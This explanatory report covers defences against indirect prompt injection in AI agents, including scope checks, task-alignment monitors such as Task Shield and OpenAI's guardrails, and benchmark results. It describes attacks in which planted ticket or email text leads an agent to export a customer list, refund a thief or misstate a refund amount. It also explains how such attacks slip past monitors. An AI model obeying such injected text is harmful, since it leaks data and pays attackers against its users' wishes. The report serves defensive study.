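# Defences against injected instructions in AI agents: context-grounding monitors and out-of-band confirmation

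## What are injected instructions, and why check for them outside the model?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a database and reading what they return. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email, post a hotel review or open a support ticket. An attacker who expects an agent to read that text can plant an instruction in it, called an injected instruction, to try to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the agent's prompt.

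Some defences change the prompt or the model by labelling untrusted text, repeating the user's request, or training the model to ignore commands in what it reads. Others work outside the model, using ordinary code, a second model or a person to act on what goes into the agent or comes out of it.

### The agent loop

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on one of the outside defences, write the agent's cycle down formally. The user gives a task T. At step t the model receives a context

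H_t = (T, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1}),

which holds the task, every action the model has taken so far (A) and every result that came back (O). From this context the model generates its next action, A_t. The action may contain text for the user, and it may contain tool calls, each of which names a function and its arguments. Software around the model runs those calls and appends the results, O_t, to the context, and the model then receives the longer context and generates again. When an action contains no tool call, the loop stops.

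A model never sends an email or opens a file directly. It writes a request, which other software carries out. Every defence outside the model depends on being able to intervene between the request and the action.

Suppose a company's support agent can read tickets, look up customers and send email. An employee asks it to read a ticket and draft a reply. At the first step, the context holds only this request, and the model produces a call to read the ticket. The software fetches the ticket and appends its text, which is a complaint about a late delivery followed by an instruction to email the customer list to an address outside the company. At the second step, the context holds two instructions, one from the employee and one from a stranger. If the model follows the first, it writes a draft and the loop ends. If it follows the second, it makes two well-formed calls, one to export the customer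 list and the next to email it.

The employee may notice nothing, because the agent can still finish with a polite draft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition where, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually cannot do, so these rates are closer to an upper bound than to a prediction of how often real attacks would succeed.

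The ticket attack needs tools that the employee's request does not, since drafting a reply doesn't require exporting a customer list. He and colleagues call this a control-flow attack. In a data-flow attack, the injected instruction changes only the arguments of calls the task already needs. For example, if the employee had also asked the agent to send the reply, a ticket could change the recipient's address, and removing unneeded tools would not prevent it. The defence by He and colleagues excludes cases where a user tells the agent to do whatever a file says, which lets anyone who can edit the file decide what the agent does.

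### Why a model can obey text it was only meant to read

Older software had a similar weakness and largely got rid of it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the value the visitor typed, so the database never treats that value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed in the same way. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

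Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that give its role, such as system prompt, user or tool result. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of roles follows these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. It scored passages of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning when they were correctly tagged, 83% when every tag was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. The score depended on the wording and hardly changed with the tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the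 time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

That result helps to explain why defences inside the prompt lower the risk without removing it. Delimiters are special characters placed around tool results, with an instruction to the model to ignore commands between them. Reminders repeat the user's request after each result. Both add text to the same input that contains the injected instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested both defences on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against a standard attack. The attack succeeded in 58% of cases with no defence, 42% with delimiters and 28% with the reminder.

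Training the model to rank instructions by their source has achieved far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that adversarial training raised the share of indirect injections the model resists from 96.23% to 99.79% on the company's own tests. On attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, though, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was still 8.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives 2.0% for the same number of attempts on a different selection of Gray Swan attacks. The card also reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, a result highlighted in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

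Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. An attacker can also put one text on a public page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. Whether the remaining risk matters depends on what the agent can do, and it clearly matters for an agent that can email out a customer list.

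### Four points where an outside check can act

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human customer-service worker. An employer expects that callers will sometimes fool its staff, so it uses software to cap the refunds staff can give. David C likewise recommends safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do. In the support-ticket case, a check can go in four places.

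The earliest point for a check is after the tool has returned the ticket and before its text joins the context. This might be a scope check, which tests whether the text falls within a permitted topic, or a detector trained on known injections. The check might also cut the result down. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have a model extract only the fields the agent needs, in the expected format, so that a lookup of an email address returns the address without the free-text comments beside it. A ticket is harder because the agent needs all of it, and Yu and colleagues add a second step for such long texts. All checks at this point share a difficulty that OpenAI describes: a well-written injection looks like ordinary business mail, and recognising it is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would help.

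A check on the proposed call comes later, after the model has asked for a tool but before the software runs it. This check can work without recognising the injection, because it only has to establish that exporting the customer list does not help to draft a reply. A second model can make that judgement, or a fixed rule can be applied by a gate, which is code that can run, refuse or hold a call regardless of the model's output. Some of Anthropic's products combine this checkpoint with the first, using probes that inspect tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous calls. The company points out that an attack must defeat both. The combination adds more protection when the two rarely miss the same attacks.

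The third point to check is outgoing data. A support agent may need an email tool, but it should not use it to send the customer list to an outside recipient. In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (the source) and a capability that does damage (the sink), so a defence can watch the sink. In ChatGPT, a mechanism named Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter that removes anything the task does not require from a tool call's arguments. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 58% to 18%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83% to 70%, because the filter removed details the agent needed.

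The last check is a person's approval. The gate holds the email while the employee looks at the recipient and the attachment and decides whether to send it. The employee can use knowledge that no monitor has, but people who must approve a long run of harmless calls may stop reading them.

### Counting the errors

A monitor can fail by blocking harmless actions or by letting harmful ones through. Suppose in one month the support agent proposes 1,010 tool calls, of which 1,000 are harmless and 10 come from injected instructions. The monitor blocks 20 of the harmless calls and 9 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and its false negative rate is 1 in 10, or 10%. Twenty of the 29 blocked calls were harmless. Harmful calls are rare in normal use, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked calls are harmless.

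Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it measures the system as a whole. Suppose 100 tickets carry an injected instruction. The model ignores 80 of them and acts on 20, and the monitor stops 18 of those. Two attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is 2%, but the monitor's false negative rate is 10% because it missed 2 of the 20. A low attack success rate can therefore be due more to the model than to the monitor.

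Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. If the agent handles 45 of 50 ordinary tickets without the monitor and 40 with it, utility has dropped from 90% to 80%. Utility and attack success rate need to be read together, because a monitor that blocks everything reduces both to zero. In a less extreme case, an injection detector that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested lowered the attack success rate to 8%, but it also lowered the agent's utility without any attack from 83% to 41%.

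The measured success rate of attacks also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. In a coding test, Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When the probes on incoming content were also running, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 4 scenarios.

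### AgentDojo

Many of the numbers in this field come from one test. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and made-up data, with marked places where an attacker could plausibly write. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives 629 cases, with 240 in the office suite, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking.

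The agent runs the full loop on each case. Afterwards, one piece of code checks whether the user's task succeeded and another checks whether the attacker's did, mostly by comparing the state of the workplace before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report utility without attacks, utility under attack, and the attack success rate. The last two can both be high, because an agent can pay the bill and also send the attacker money.

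An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. One travel task required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. The attack succeeded in 0% of cases, often because the agent did only one of the two. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, criticises this yes-or-no scoring as too coarse and favours judging the agent's whole course of action instead. A zero can also mislead if the model is only delaying. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt, but the model often put off payments that were vaguely specified, so the experimenters told it to act without asking for clarification.

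AgentDojo is an old test by the field's standards, though it has been extended. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* fixed bugs and added injection tasks about bulk data theft, and the version used in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949 cases. But its stock attacks have become too easy to stop. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached an attack success rate of zero just by having a language model clean each tool result, and took this as evidence that the benchmark was too weak. Where the injected text is placed also affects which models look safer. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and moved the same injected text from a tool's output to the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. This reversed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

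Researchers now use AgentDojo mainly as a common baseline and as a starting point for new tests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps AgentDojo's workplaces but replaces its fixed attacks with ones that adapt to the defence being tested. It finds that the fixed attacks often make defences look much better than they are. *Heads of Security* (October 2026), a defence paper, still reports AgentDojo results, alongside results from AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, and WASP, which plants its injections in Reddit and GitLab pages.

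## How can a check tell that an instruction is off-topic?

The support agent in the ticket example has a narrow job that doesn't include emailing out the customer list. A scope check looks for this kind of mismatch. The agent's operator writes down what the agent is for, and a separate classifier labels each text as inside or outside that description, without needing a list of known attacks. Context-grounding monitors are checks outside the agent's prompt that compare content or a proposed action with the agent's expected topic or task, and a scope check is the simplest kind.

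Vendors also sell contextual grounding checks, which have a similar name to context-grounding monitors but do a different job. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes an Amazon product that compares a chatbot's answer with a reference source and the user's question to catch made-up statements. It scores each answer for grounding and relevance and blocks those that fall below a threshold. The check assumes the source is correct, which a defence against injected instructions cannot do. If a ticket contains a false refund policy and the agent repeats it, the answer is still well grounded. Palo Alto Networks' *Define AI Content Boundaries with Custom Topic Guardrails* lists contextual grounding and topic guardrails as separate products, and only the topic guardrails are scope checks.

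### Two classifiers from 2024

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe scope checks built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Their main concern was ordinary users who wander off the subject, such as someone asking a healthcare policy chatbot to write Python code. They define the check as a function

F(S, U) → {0, 1},

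where S is the system prompt that sets the chatbot's scope, U is the user's message, and 1 means off-topic. The classifier first computes a score p between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a message counts as off-topic. A low threshold catches more off-topic messages and also blocks more legitimate ones. Operators at the agency typically chose values between 0.4 and 0.6.

Chua and colleagues tried two designs. The bi-encoder runs the scope and the message separately through an embedding model, which turns each into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Extra trained layers then relate the two sets of vectors, reduce each set to a single vector and compute p from the pair. The cross-encoder processes the scope and the message as one sequence, so it can relate words in one to words in the other from the start. It tends to be more accurate on short texts, while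 the bi-encoder handles long scope descriptions better.

A new chatbot has no users yet, so there are no real messages to train on. Chua and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write system prompts for many kinds of application, along with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. They varied the domain, style and length, inserted random seed words, and asked for awkward cases such as very short or multilingual messages. This gave more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and messages, of which they used a small part. The results below are for 17,201 pairs held back from training. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic messages that the method flagged.

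| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge, without examples | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of general-purpose embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 |

These scores overstate performance because the same model wrote the training and test messages. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote the test messages instead, recall was 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. On JailbreakBench, a public set that includes prompts designed to make models break their rules, recall fell to 0.68 for the cross-encoder and 0.82 for the bi-encoder.

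Real users' questions are harder still to classify. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested off-topic classifiers on 200 real questions to a JPMorgan chatbot about cash management, of which people had labelled 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. The best classifier, a small model trained partly on synthetic questions, was right 76% of the time, while a check that approved everything would have been right 77% of the time. Macro F1 is a fairer measure here because it combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the two classes, so the rarer one counts equally. The trained classifier scored 0.66, GPT-5.2 prompted as a judge scored 0.45, and approving everything would have scored about 0.44. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the test covers one chatbot and only 46 off-topic questions, and another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt. But the drop from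 0.99 is large, probably because real questions fall nearer the edge of a scope than invented ones.

### A language model as the judge

OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* guardrail requires no training. The operator chooses a model and describes the permitted scope to it. The documentation's example is customer support for an online shop, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions. The model labels the text as on-topic or off-topic and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The guardrail triggers if the model labels the text as off-topic with a confidence at or above the operator's threshold, which is 0.7 in the example.

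Unlike Chua and colleagues' p, this score measures confidence in the verdict, whether that verdict is on-topic or off-topic. In the documentation's sample result, for example, the model judges a text on-topic with a confidence of 0.85. Another difference is that the model writes the score as part of its answer. Chua and colleagues plotted their cross-encoder's scores against how often messages were actually off-topic and found a close match. Without a similar test, an operator has little reason to think that verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

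The advantage of a judge is that its scope can be changed by editing a description, without retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the scope check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents and found that the wording of this description matters a great deal. The test used AgentDojo's four workplaces, but not its attacks, and included difficult off-topic messages made by sending one agent a request meant for another, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent. The judge caught 57.3% of off-topic messages with only a general description of the agent, 83.3% with an allowlist of the kinds of request the agent may handle, and 93.5% after one round of rewording based on the judge's mistakes. All three versions wrongly blocked 3.6% to 3.7% of legitimate messages.

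Used alone, a blocklist of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of overt attacks but only 14.5% of off-topic messages. Nobody can list everything that a banking agent is not for. Adding the blocklist to the allowlist more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked, to 8.2%. The labelling favours the allowlist, because Pal and colleagues based the correct labels on the same allowlist that they gave the judge.

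Writing a good allowlist takes continuing work. At Uber, a language model drafts it from the agent's code, tools and prompts. The check then runs in shadow mode, where it records verdicts on live traffic without enforcing them, and the operators add to the list any legitimate requests that the draft missed. A person reviews every change before it takes effect. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the check blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and lets through fewer than 2% of the interactions it should block.

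### Can the agent keep to its own scope?

Instead of using a separate classifier, an operator could write the scope into the agent's prompt and rely on the agent to refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each agent's prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour. The off-topic questions came from a multiple-choice exam on factual subjects. A Llama model then rewrote each question to look like part of the agent's business while keeping its content.

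The disguise worked on most of the 20 open-weight models. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3% of the plain questions and 28.7% of the disguised ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 69.7% and 4.2%. Some closed models of the time did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both kinds and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 99%, although GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 63.4%. How well a model stays within its scope therefore depends on the model, and newer ones may do better.

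A better reason for checking outside the model is that answering one off-topic question can make an agent less likely to refuse others. Lei and colleagues had a human resources agent answer one disguised off-topic question, then tested it again in the same conversation. With Llama 3.3 70B, refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%, and refusals of disguised ones from 68.9% to 2.8%. An earlier mistake by the agent cannot affect a classifier that receives only the scope and the latest text.

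Changing the prompt can fix part of the problem. A short reminder to return to the system prompt, added after each question, raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%. But the same reminder cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of legitimate questions from 74% to 37%. Disguised questions can also get past a separate classifier, which is often a smaller model than the agent. The advantage of a separate classifier is that ordinary code can enforce its verdict even when the agent has gone wrong.

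### From user messages to tool results

The tests so far cover what users type and what agents answer, but injected instructions arrive in tool results. Pal and colleagues exclude indirect prompt injection from their threat model because Uber's check covers only the user's message and the agent's final response, not what the agent reads or does in between.

The same gap can appear in an agent built with OpenAI's software. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, its ready-made agent wrapper runs most guardrails only on the agent's input and output, so a ticket fetched by a tool would never reach Off Topic Prompts. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes the exception, a guardrail that compares each tool call and its result with the user's request. An operator who wants a scope check on tickets has to add it where that guardrail runs. The default settings also treat text as having passed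 when a guardrail fails to run, for instance because the configuration names a model that doesn't exist. A strict mode raises an error instead.

Moving the check to tool results also makes the classification harder. A user's message usually contains one request, and if the check blocks it, the user can rephrase. Uber's check blocked 92.2% of messages that joined a legitimate request to a forbidden one, which is reasonable in a chat. The same check applied to a ticket would discard the customer's complaint along with the attacker's addition. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report thrown away because of one injected sentence. Anyone able to add a sentence to a document could then stop the agent from reading it.

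*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) describes a method that divides a document into segments, classifies each one and joins the clean segments back together. Deciding where to divide the text is difficult. *PromptLocate* (2025) points out that one instruction may run across several segments, none of which contains enough of it to look suspicious, so its method also searches groups of segments. Some segments can be judged only in the context of the whole page. A form asking for a password is normal on a login page, but a second form with the same purpose is a warning sign. *WebSentinel* (2026) therefore gives its classifier both the segment and the surrounding page.

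Topic alone is also a poor guide to what to remove. A customer may mention that the late parcel was a wedding present, which is irrelevant to the shop's business but harmless. A document may also contain instructions that the agent needs, such as the steps for returning an item. *AlignSentinel* (2026) criticises earlier detectors for treating every instruction in external content as malicious. It sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that agree with it, and text with no instruction. *MAS-Guard* (2026) gives a language model the tool result and the user's latest message, and has it judge whether the result works as a live instruction to the assistant, for example by sending it on an unauthorised side task. Sensitive data in the result does not count as an injection by itself. For a scope check on tickets, the sensible rule is to remove a passage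 only if it is an instruction addressed to the agent and falls outside the scope.

Datta and colleagues' method, SONAR, uses no generative model. It relies on natural language inference, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SONAR scores each sentence of the retrieved text against the user's instruction and against the other sentences, then links the sentences in a graph weighted by those scores. It removes the sentences that fit the instruction worst, along with their closely linked neighbours, which helps when an injection runs over several sentences. In their tests, this brought attack success close to zero. SONAR targets attacks meant to divert the model from the user's task to a different one, which creates a mismatch that the scores can detect.

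### On-topic injections

Suppose the support agent's written scope covers orders, deliveries, returns and refunds for an online shop. The check splits the ticket from the earlier example in two. The complaint about a late delivery is in scope and passes. The instruction to email the customer list to an outside address is addressed to the agent and is unrelated to any permitted topic, so the check removes it. The agent receives only the complaint and drafts an apology.

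Now suppose the ticket contains the same complaint, followed by a request to refund the order to a new bank account. The writer is a thief who has obtained the order number. The check passes the whole ticket because refunds are in scope, late parcels are a common reason for them, and every sentence looks like support work. If the agent has a refund tool and acts on the request, the shop pays the thief, even though the employee asked only for a draft reply. This is an on-topic injection, an injected instruction that fits the agent's subject or task.

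A more accurate classifier could not tell a thief's ticket from one sent by a real customer who has changed banks, because both could contain exactly the same words. The check uses only the scope and the text, so it must give both tickets the same answer, and any setting that stops the thief also stops the customer. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the ticket and who owns the account, and neither fact is in the text.

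A scope check can show that a passage is outside the agent's subject. This is good evidence against the passage if it is an instruction, but weak evidence against any other kind of content. The check cannot show that a passage within the subject is true, or that its author is entitled to what they ask for. It also becomes weaker as the scope widens. Chua and colleagues note that "off-topic" loses most of its meaning for a chatbot that may discuss anything, and the same is true for a personal assistant that handles all of someone's email.

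Attackers already write injected instructions that are on topic. OpenAI published a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that took the form of a friendly email about restructuring materials. The email listed plausible action items and described sending an employee's name and address to an outside system as a compliance step. In the test, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. The email closely fitted that request, and the attack worked half the time.

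*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) argues that the authority of a text's source should define an attack, and that the text's subject and wording cannot. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which gives $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The buyer may describe the damage but has no authority over the amount, so the buyer's figure counts as an injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

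The buyer can demand the false amount directly, or can present it without an instruction by inventing a policy that adds repair costs, warning that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, or stating that $1,074.99 is the authorised total. Zhang and colleagues wrote such variants for 90 cases and tested them on five models, with a defence that detects and removes injected text. Attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, while those that made a false statement about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time. A rule that removes only out-of-scope instructions would miss the false statement, because it is in scope and isn't an instruction.

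The scope check still limits what an attacker can ask for. The thief has to find a harmful action that is part of the agent's normal work, and the number of such actions depends on the agent's tools. If the agent has no refund tool, the thief can get it only to draft a reply, which an employee will read before sending.

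## How does a monitor judge whether a tool call serves the user's request?

The thief's ticket passed the scope check because refunds are part of the support agent's job. But the employee had asked the agent only to read the ticket and draft a reply. Issuing a refund doesn't help draft a reply, so a monitor that had the employee's request could block the refund without knowing who wrote the ticket. A monitor that compares tool calls with the user's request in this way is called a task-alignment check.

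*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the question "Is this harmful?" with "Does this serve the intended tasks?" Harm is hard to judge from an action alone, since sending a file or paying a bill can be harmless or a theft depending on whether the user wants it. Some unwanted instructions also look innocent. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to prepare the spaghetti carbonara on a menu, and the menu's footer contains an instruction to give recipes and cost breakdowns for every dish. A harm detector would find nothing wrong with that instruction, but following it would make the user pay for pages of text they never asked for.

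Checking whether a tool call serves the user's request also depends less on the attacker's wording. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that many defences test whether retrieved text looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker writes that text and can reword it until it passes while keeping the same goal. A task-alignment check starts from the user's request, which someone who plants text on a web page can't edit.

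### Task Shield, step by step

Task Shield is a language model that checks each message in the agent's conversation. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the shield.

The shield first extracts instructions from the user's messages, which form the user task set, T_u. Questions count as instructions, so "Where is the dinner on May 24th?" becomes an instruction to find the dinner's location. The shield also extracts instructions from the agent's own messages and from tool results, including implied instructions and ones nested inside others, because any instruction it misses at this stage goes unchecked.

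Next comes the comparison. Let e be an instruction or tool call from the agent or a tool, t one of the user's tasks, and H the conversation so far. The relation

ContributesTo(e, t | H)

is true if e helps to achieve t, given H. An instruction is aligned if it contributes to at least one task in T_u.

Jia and colleagues found a yes-or-no answer too rigid, since many useful calls help only indirectly. The model instead gives each pair a score s(e, t) between 0 and 1. An essential step gets 1, a reasonable attempt or step along the way gets an intermediate score, and a call that contributes nothing gets 0. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score, because the file may not be there.

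The model must also read a tool call's arguments and score the call 0 if they don't fit the task. For example, an email to Bob scores 0 if the user asked for an email to Alice. This extends the check to data-flow attacks, at least when the request names the right value.

The shield then adds up the scores over all the user's tasks:

S(e) = Σ s(e, t), for every t in T_u,

and treats e as misaligned if S(e) = 0. In the support-ticket example, T_u contains two tasks, reading the ticket and drafting a reply. With invented but plausible scores, the totals come out as follows.

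| Proposed call | Read the ticket | Draft a reply | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Runs |
| Look up the customer's order | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Runs |
| Export the customer list | 0 | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Refund the order to a new account | 0 | 0 | 0 | Blocked |

No score can be negative, so the total is 0 only when every score is 0. The sum therefore shows only whether any task received a positive score, and a call with a total of 1.5 is no safer than one with 0.5. If the model gave the export 0.1 because a reply might need customer data, the export would run. An operator could raise the published algorithm's threshold above 0, but this would first block the intermediate steps that the graded scores were meant to protect. A raised threshold would also be easier to pass in a long request than in a short one, because each extra task can add to the total.

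Other task-alignment checks are also lenient. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) checks the descriptions of tools before an agent uses them. Its prompt instructs the model to count gathering information for the task as aligned and to reject a tool only if it is completely unrelated. This leniency is practical because early steps often seem only distantly related to the goal, and blocking a necessary one can end the whole task.

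In the last step, Task Shield stops any misaligned tool call and sends the agent feedback that identifies the problem, explains the risk and repeats the user's tasks. The agent can then try again, over several rounds if necessary. If a tool result, such as a ticket, contains a misaligned instruction, Task Shield passes on the original text with feedback attached, so the agent still reads the injected instruction, but with a warning. If the agent follows the instruction anyway, the check on tool calls has to catch the resulting call.

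### What Task Shield achieved on AgentDojo

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, using a stock attack that presents the injected instruction as urgent. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 47.69% to 2.07%, and utility under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%.

Utility rose because an agent that follows an injected instruction often neglects the user's task. The effect was largest in the office suite, where utility under attack rose from 24.17% to 62.50%, the same as without any attack. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71 of 97 tasks with the shield and 67 without it. That difference means little, since each task had only one trial and the figures without a defence came from data published with AgentDojo. But the drop from 300 successful attacks to 13 is far too large to be due to chance.

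Nine of the 13 remaining successes were in the banking workplace, which has fewer than a quarter of the cases. This is probably because many of the user's own tasks there involve sending money, so an injected payment looks more like part of the task.

The shield also worked with GPT-4o mini, cutting attack success from 27.19% to 2.23%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, attack success fell from 8.43% to 0.95%, but utility under attack also fell, from 34.66% to 30.05%. Jia and colleagues list weaker models and attacks designed with the shield in mind as limitations. The models and the stock attack are now old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but later monitors use closely related methods.

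### OpenAI's guardrail

OpenAI's Prompt Injection Detection guardrail makes a similar comparison before and after a tool call runs. A language model first judges whether the proposed call fits the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes two calls, one to fetch the weather and one to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The wire transfer triggers the guardrail. Once a call has run, the model judges the result in the same way, and flags a weather report that also contains the user's bank balance.

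As with Off Topic Prompts, the operator sets the confidence level at which the guardrail triggers. According to OpenAI, the software then rejects the call or result by default and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. The operator can choose to halt the run instead.

The guardrail is meant to allow clumsy actions that are reasonable for the user's goal. Its rule for tool results is stricter because it covers unrelated extra data as well as injected instructions. This could cause trouble with ordinary business software. For example, a customer database may return a whole record, including a birthday, when the agent needed only an address.

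OpenAI first tested the guardrail on 1,000 synthetic traces, which are records of an agent's conversation and tool calls. Half of the traces contained a misaligned action. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned traces, and GPT-5 caught 99.8%.

These traces were probably easy. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a half-hour meeting with Priya, and the agent also calls a function that lists bank accounts. The judge can tell from the function's name that the call doesn't serve the request, without examining any arguments or knowing the user's habits. Suppose instead that the agent schedules the meeting but invites an outside address, because an email claimed that Priya had changed hers. The function is then right, and only one argument is wrong. Catching the bank call is weak evidence that a judge would catch the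 false address.

OpenAI has since replaced this test with a harder one. It combines 1,046 traces from AgentDojo with 537 synthetic ones. Of these, 1,486 are misaligned and 97 are harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, GPT-5 caught 58% of the misaligned traces. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini caught none.

Much of this drop comes from having so few harmless traces. One false alarm among 97 is a rate of 1.03%, so staying under 1% means having none. If the judge flags even one harmless trace with full confidence, the catch rate then falls to zero. At a looser setting, GPT-4.1 mini caught at least 95% of the misaligned traces with a precision of 99.86%, which works out to about two false alarms among the 97 harmless traces.

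Two in 97 is about 2%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 7%. The low end would be a minor nuisance for an operator, while at the high end staff will want to switch the guardrail off. The test is therefore least precise about the error that users would encounter most often.

The guardrail also takes time. The median check took 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 4.0 seconds with GPT-5, and the slowest 5% of checks took more than 2.6 and 6.7 seconds. Because the guardrail runs before and after every call, a task with ten tool calls would take about 30 seconds longer with GPT-4.1 mini and 80 seconds longer with GPT-5. OpenAI found that leaving out the judge's written explanation cut the median time by 40% on average without making detection worse.

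### AlignmentCheck

Meta's monitor examines more of the agent's output. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source set of guardrails that includes AlignmentCheck, a language model that audits the agent's reasoning. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, the monitor reads the entire trace and compares it with the user's stated objective, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. AlignmentCheck works alongside PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans incoming text for attempts to override the model's instructions.

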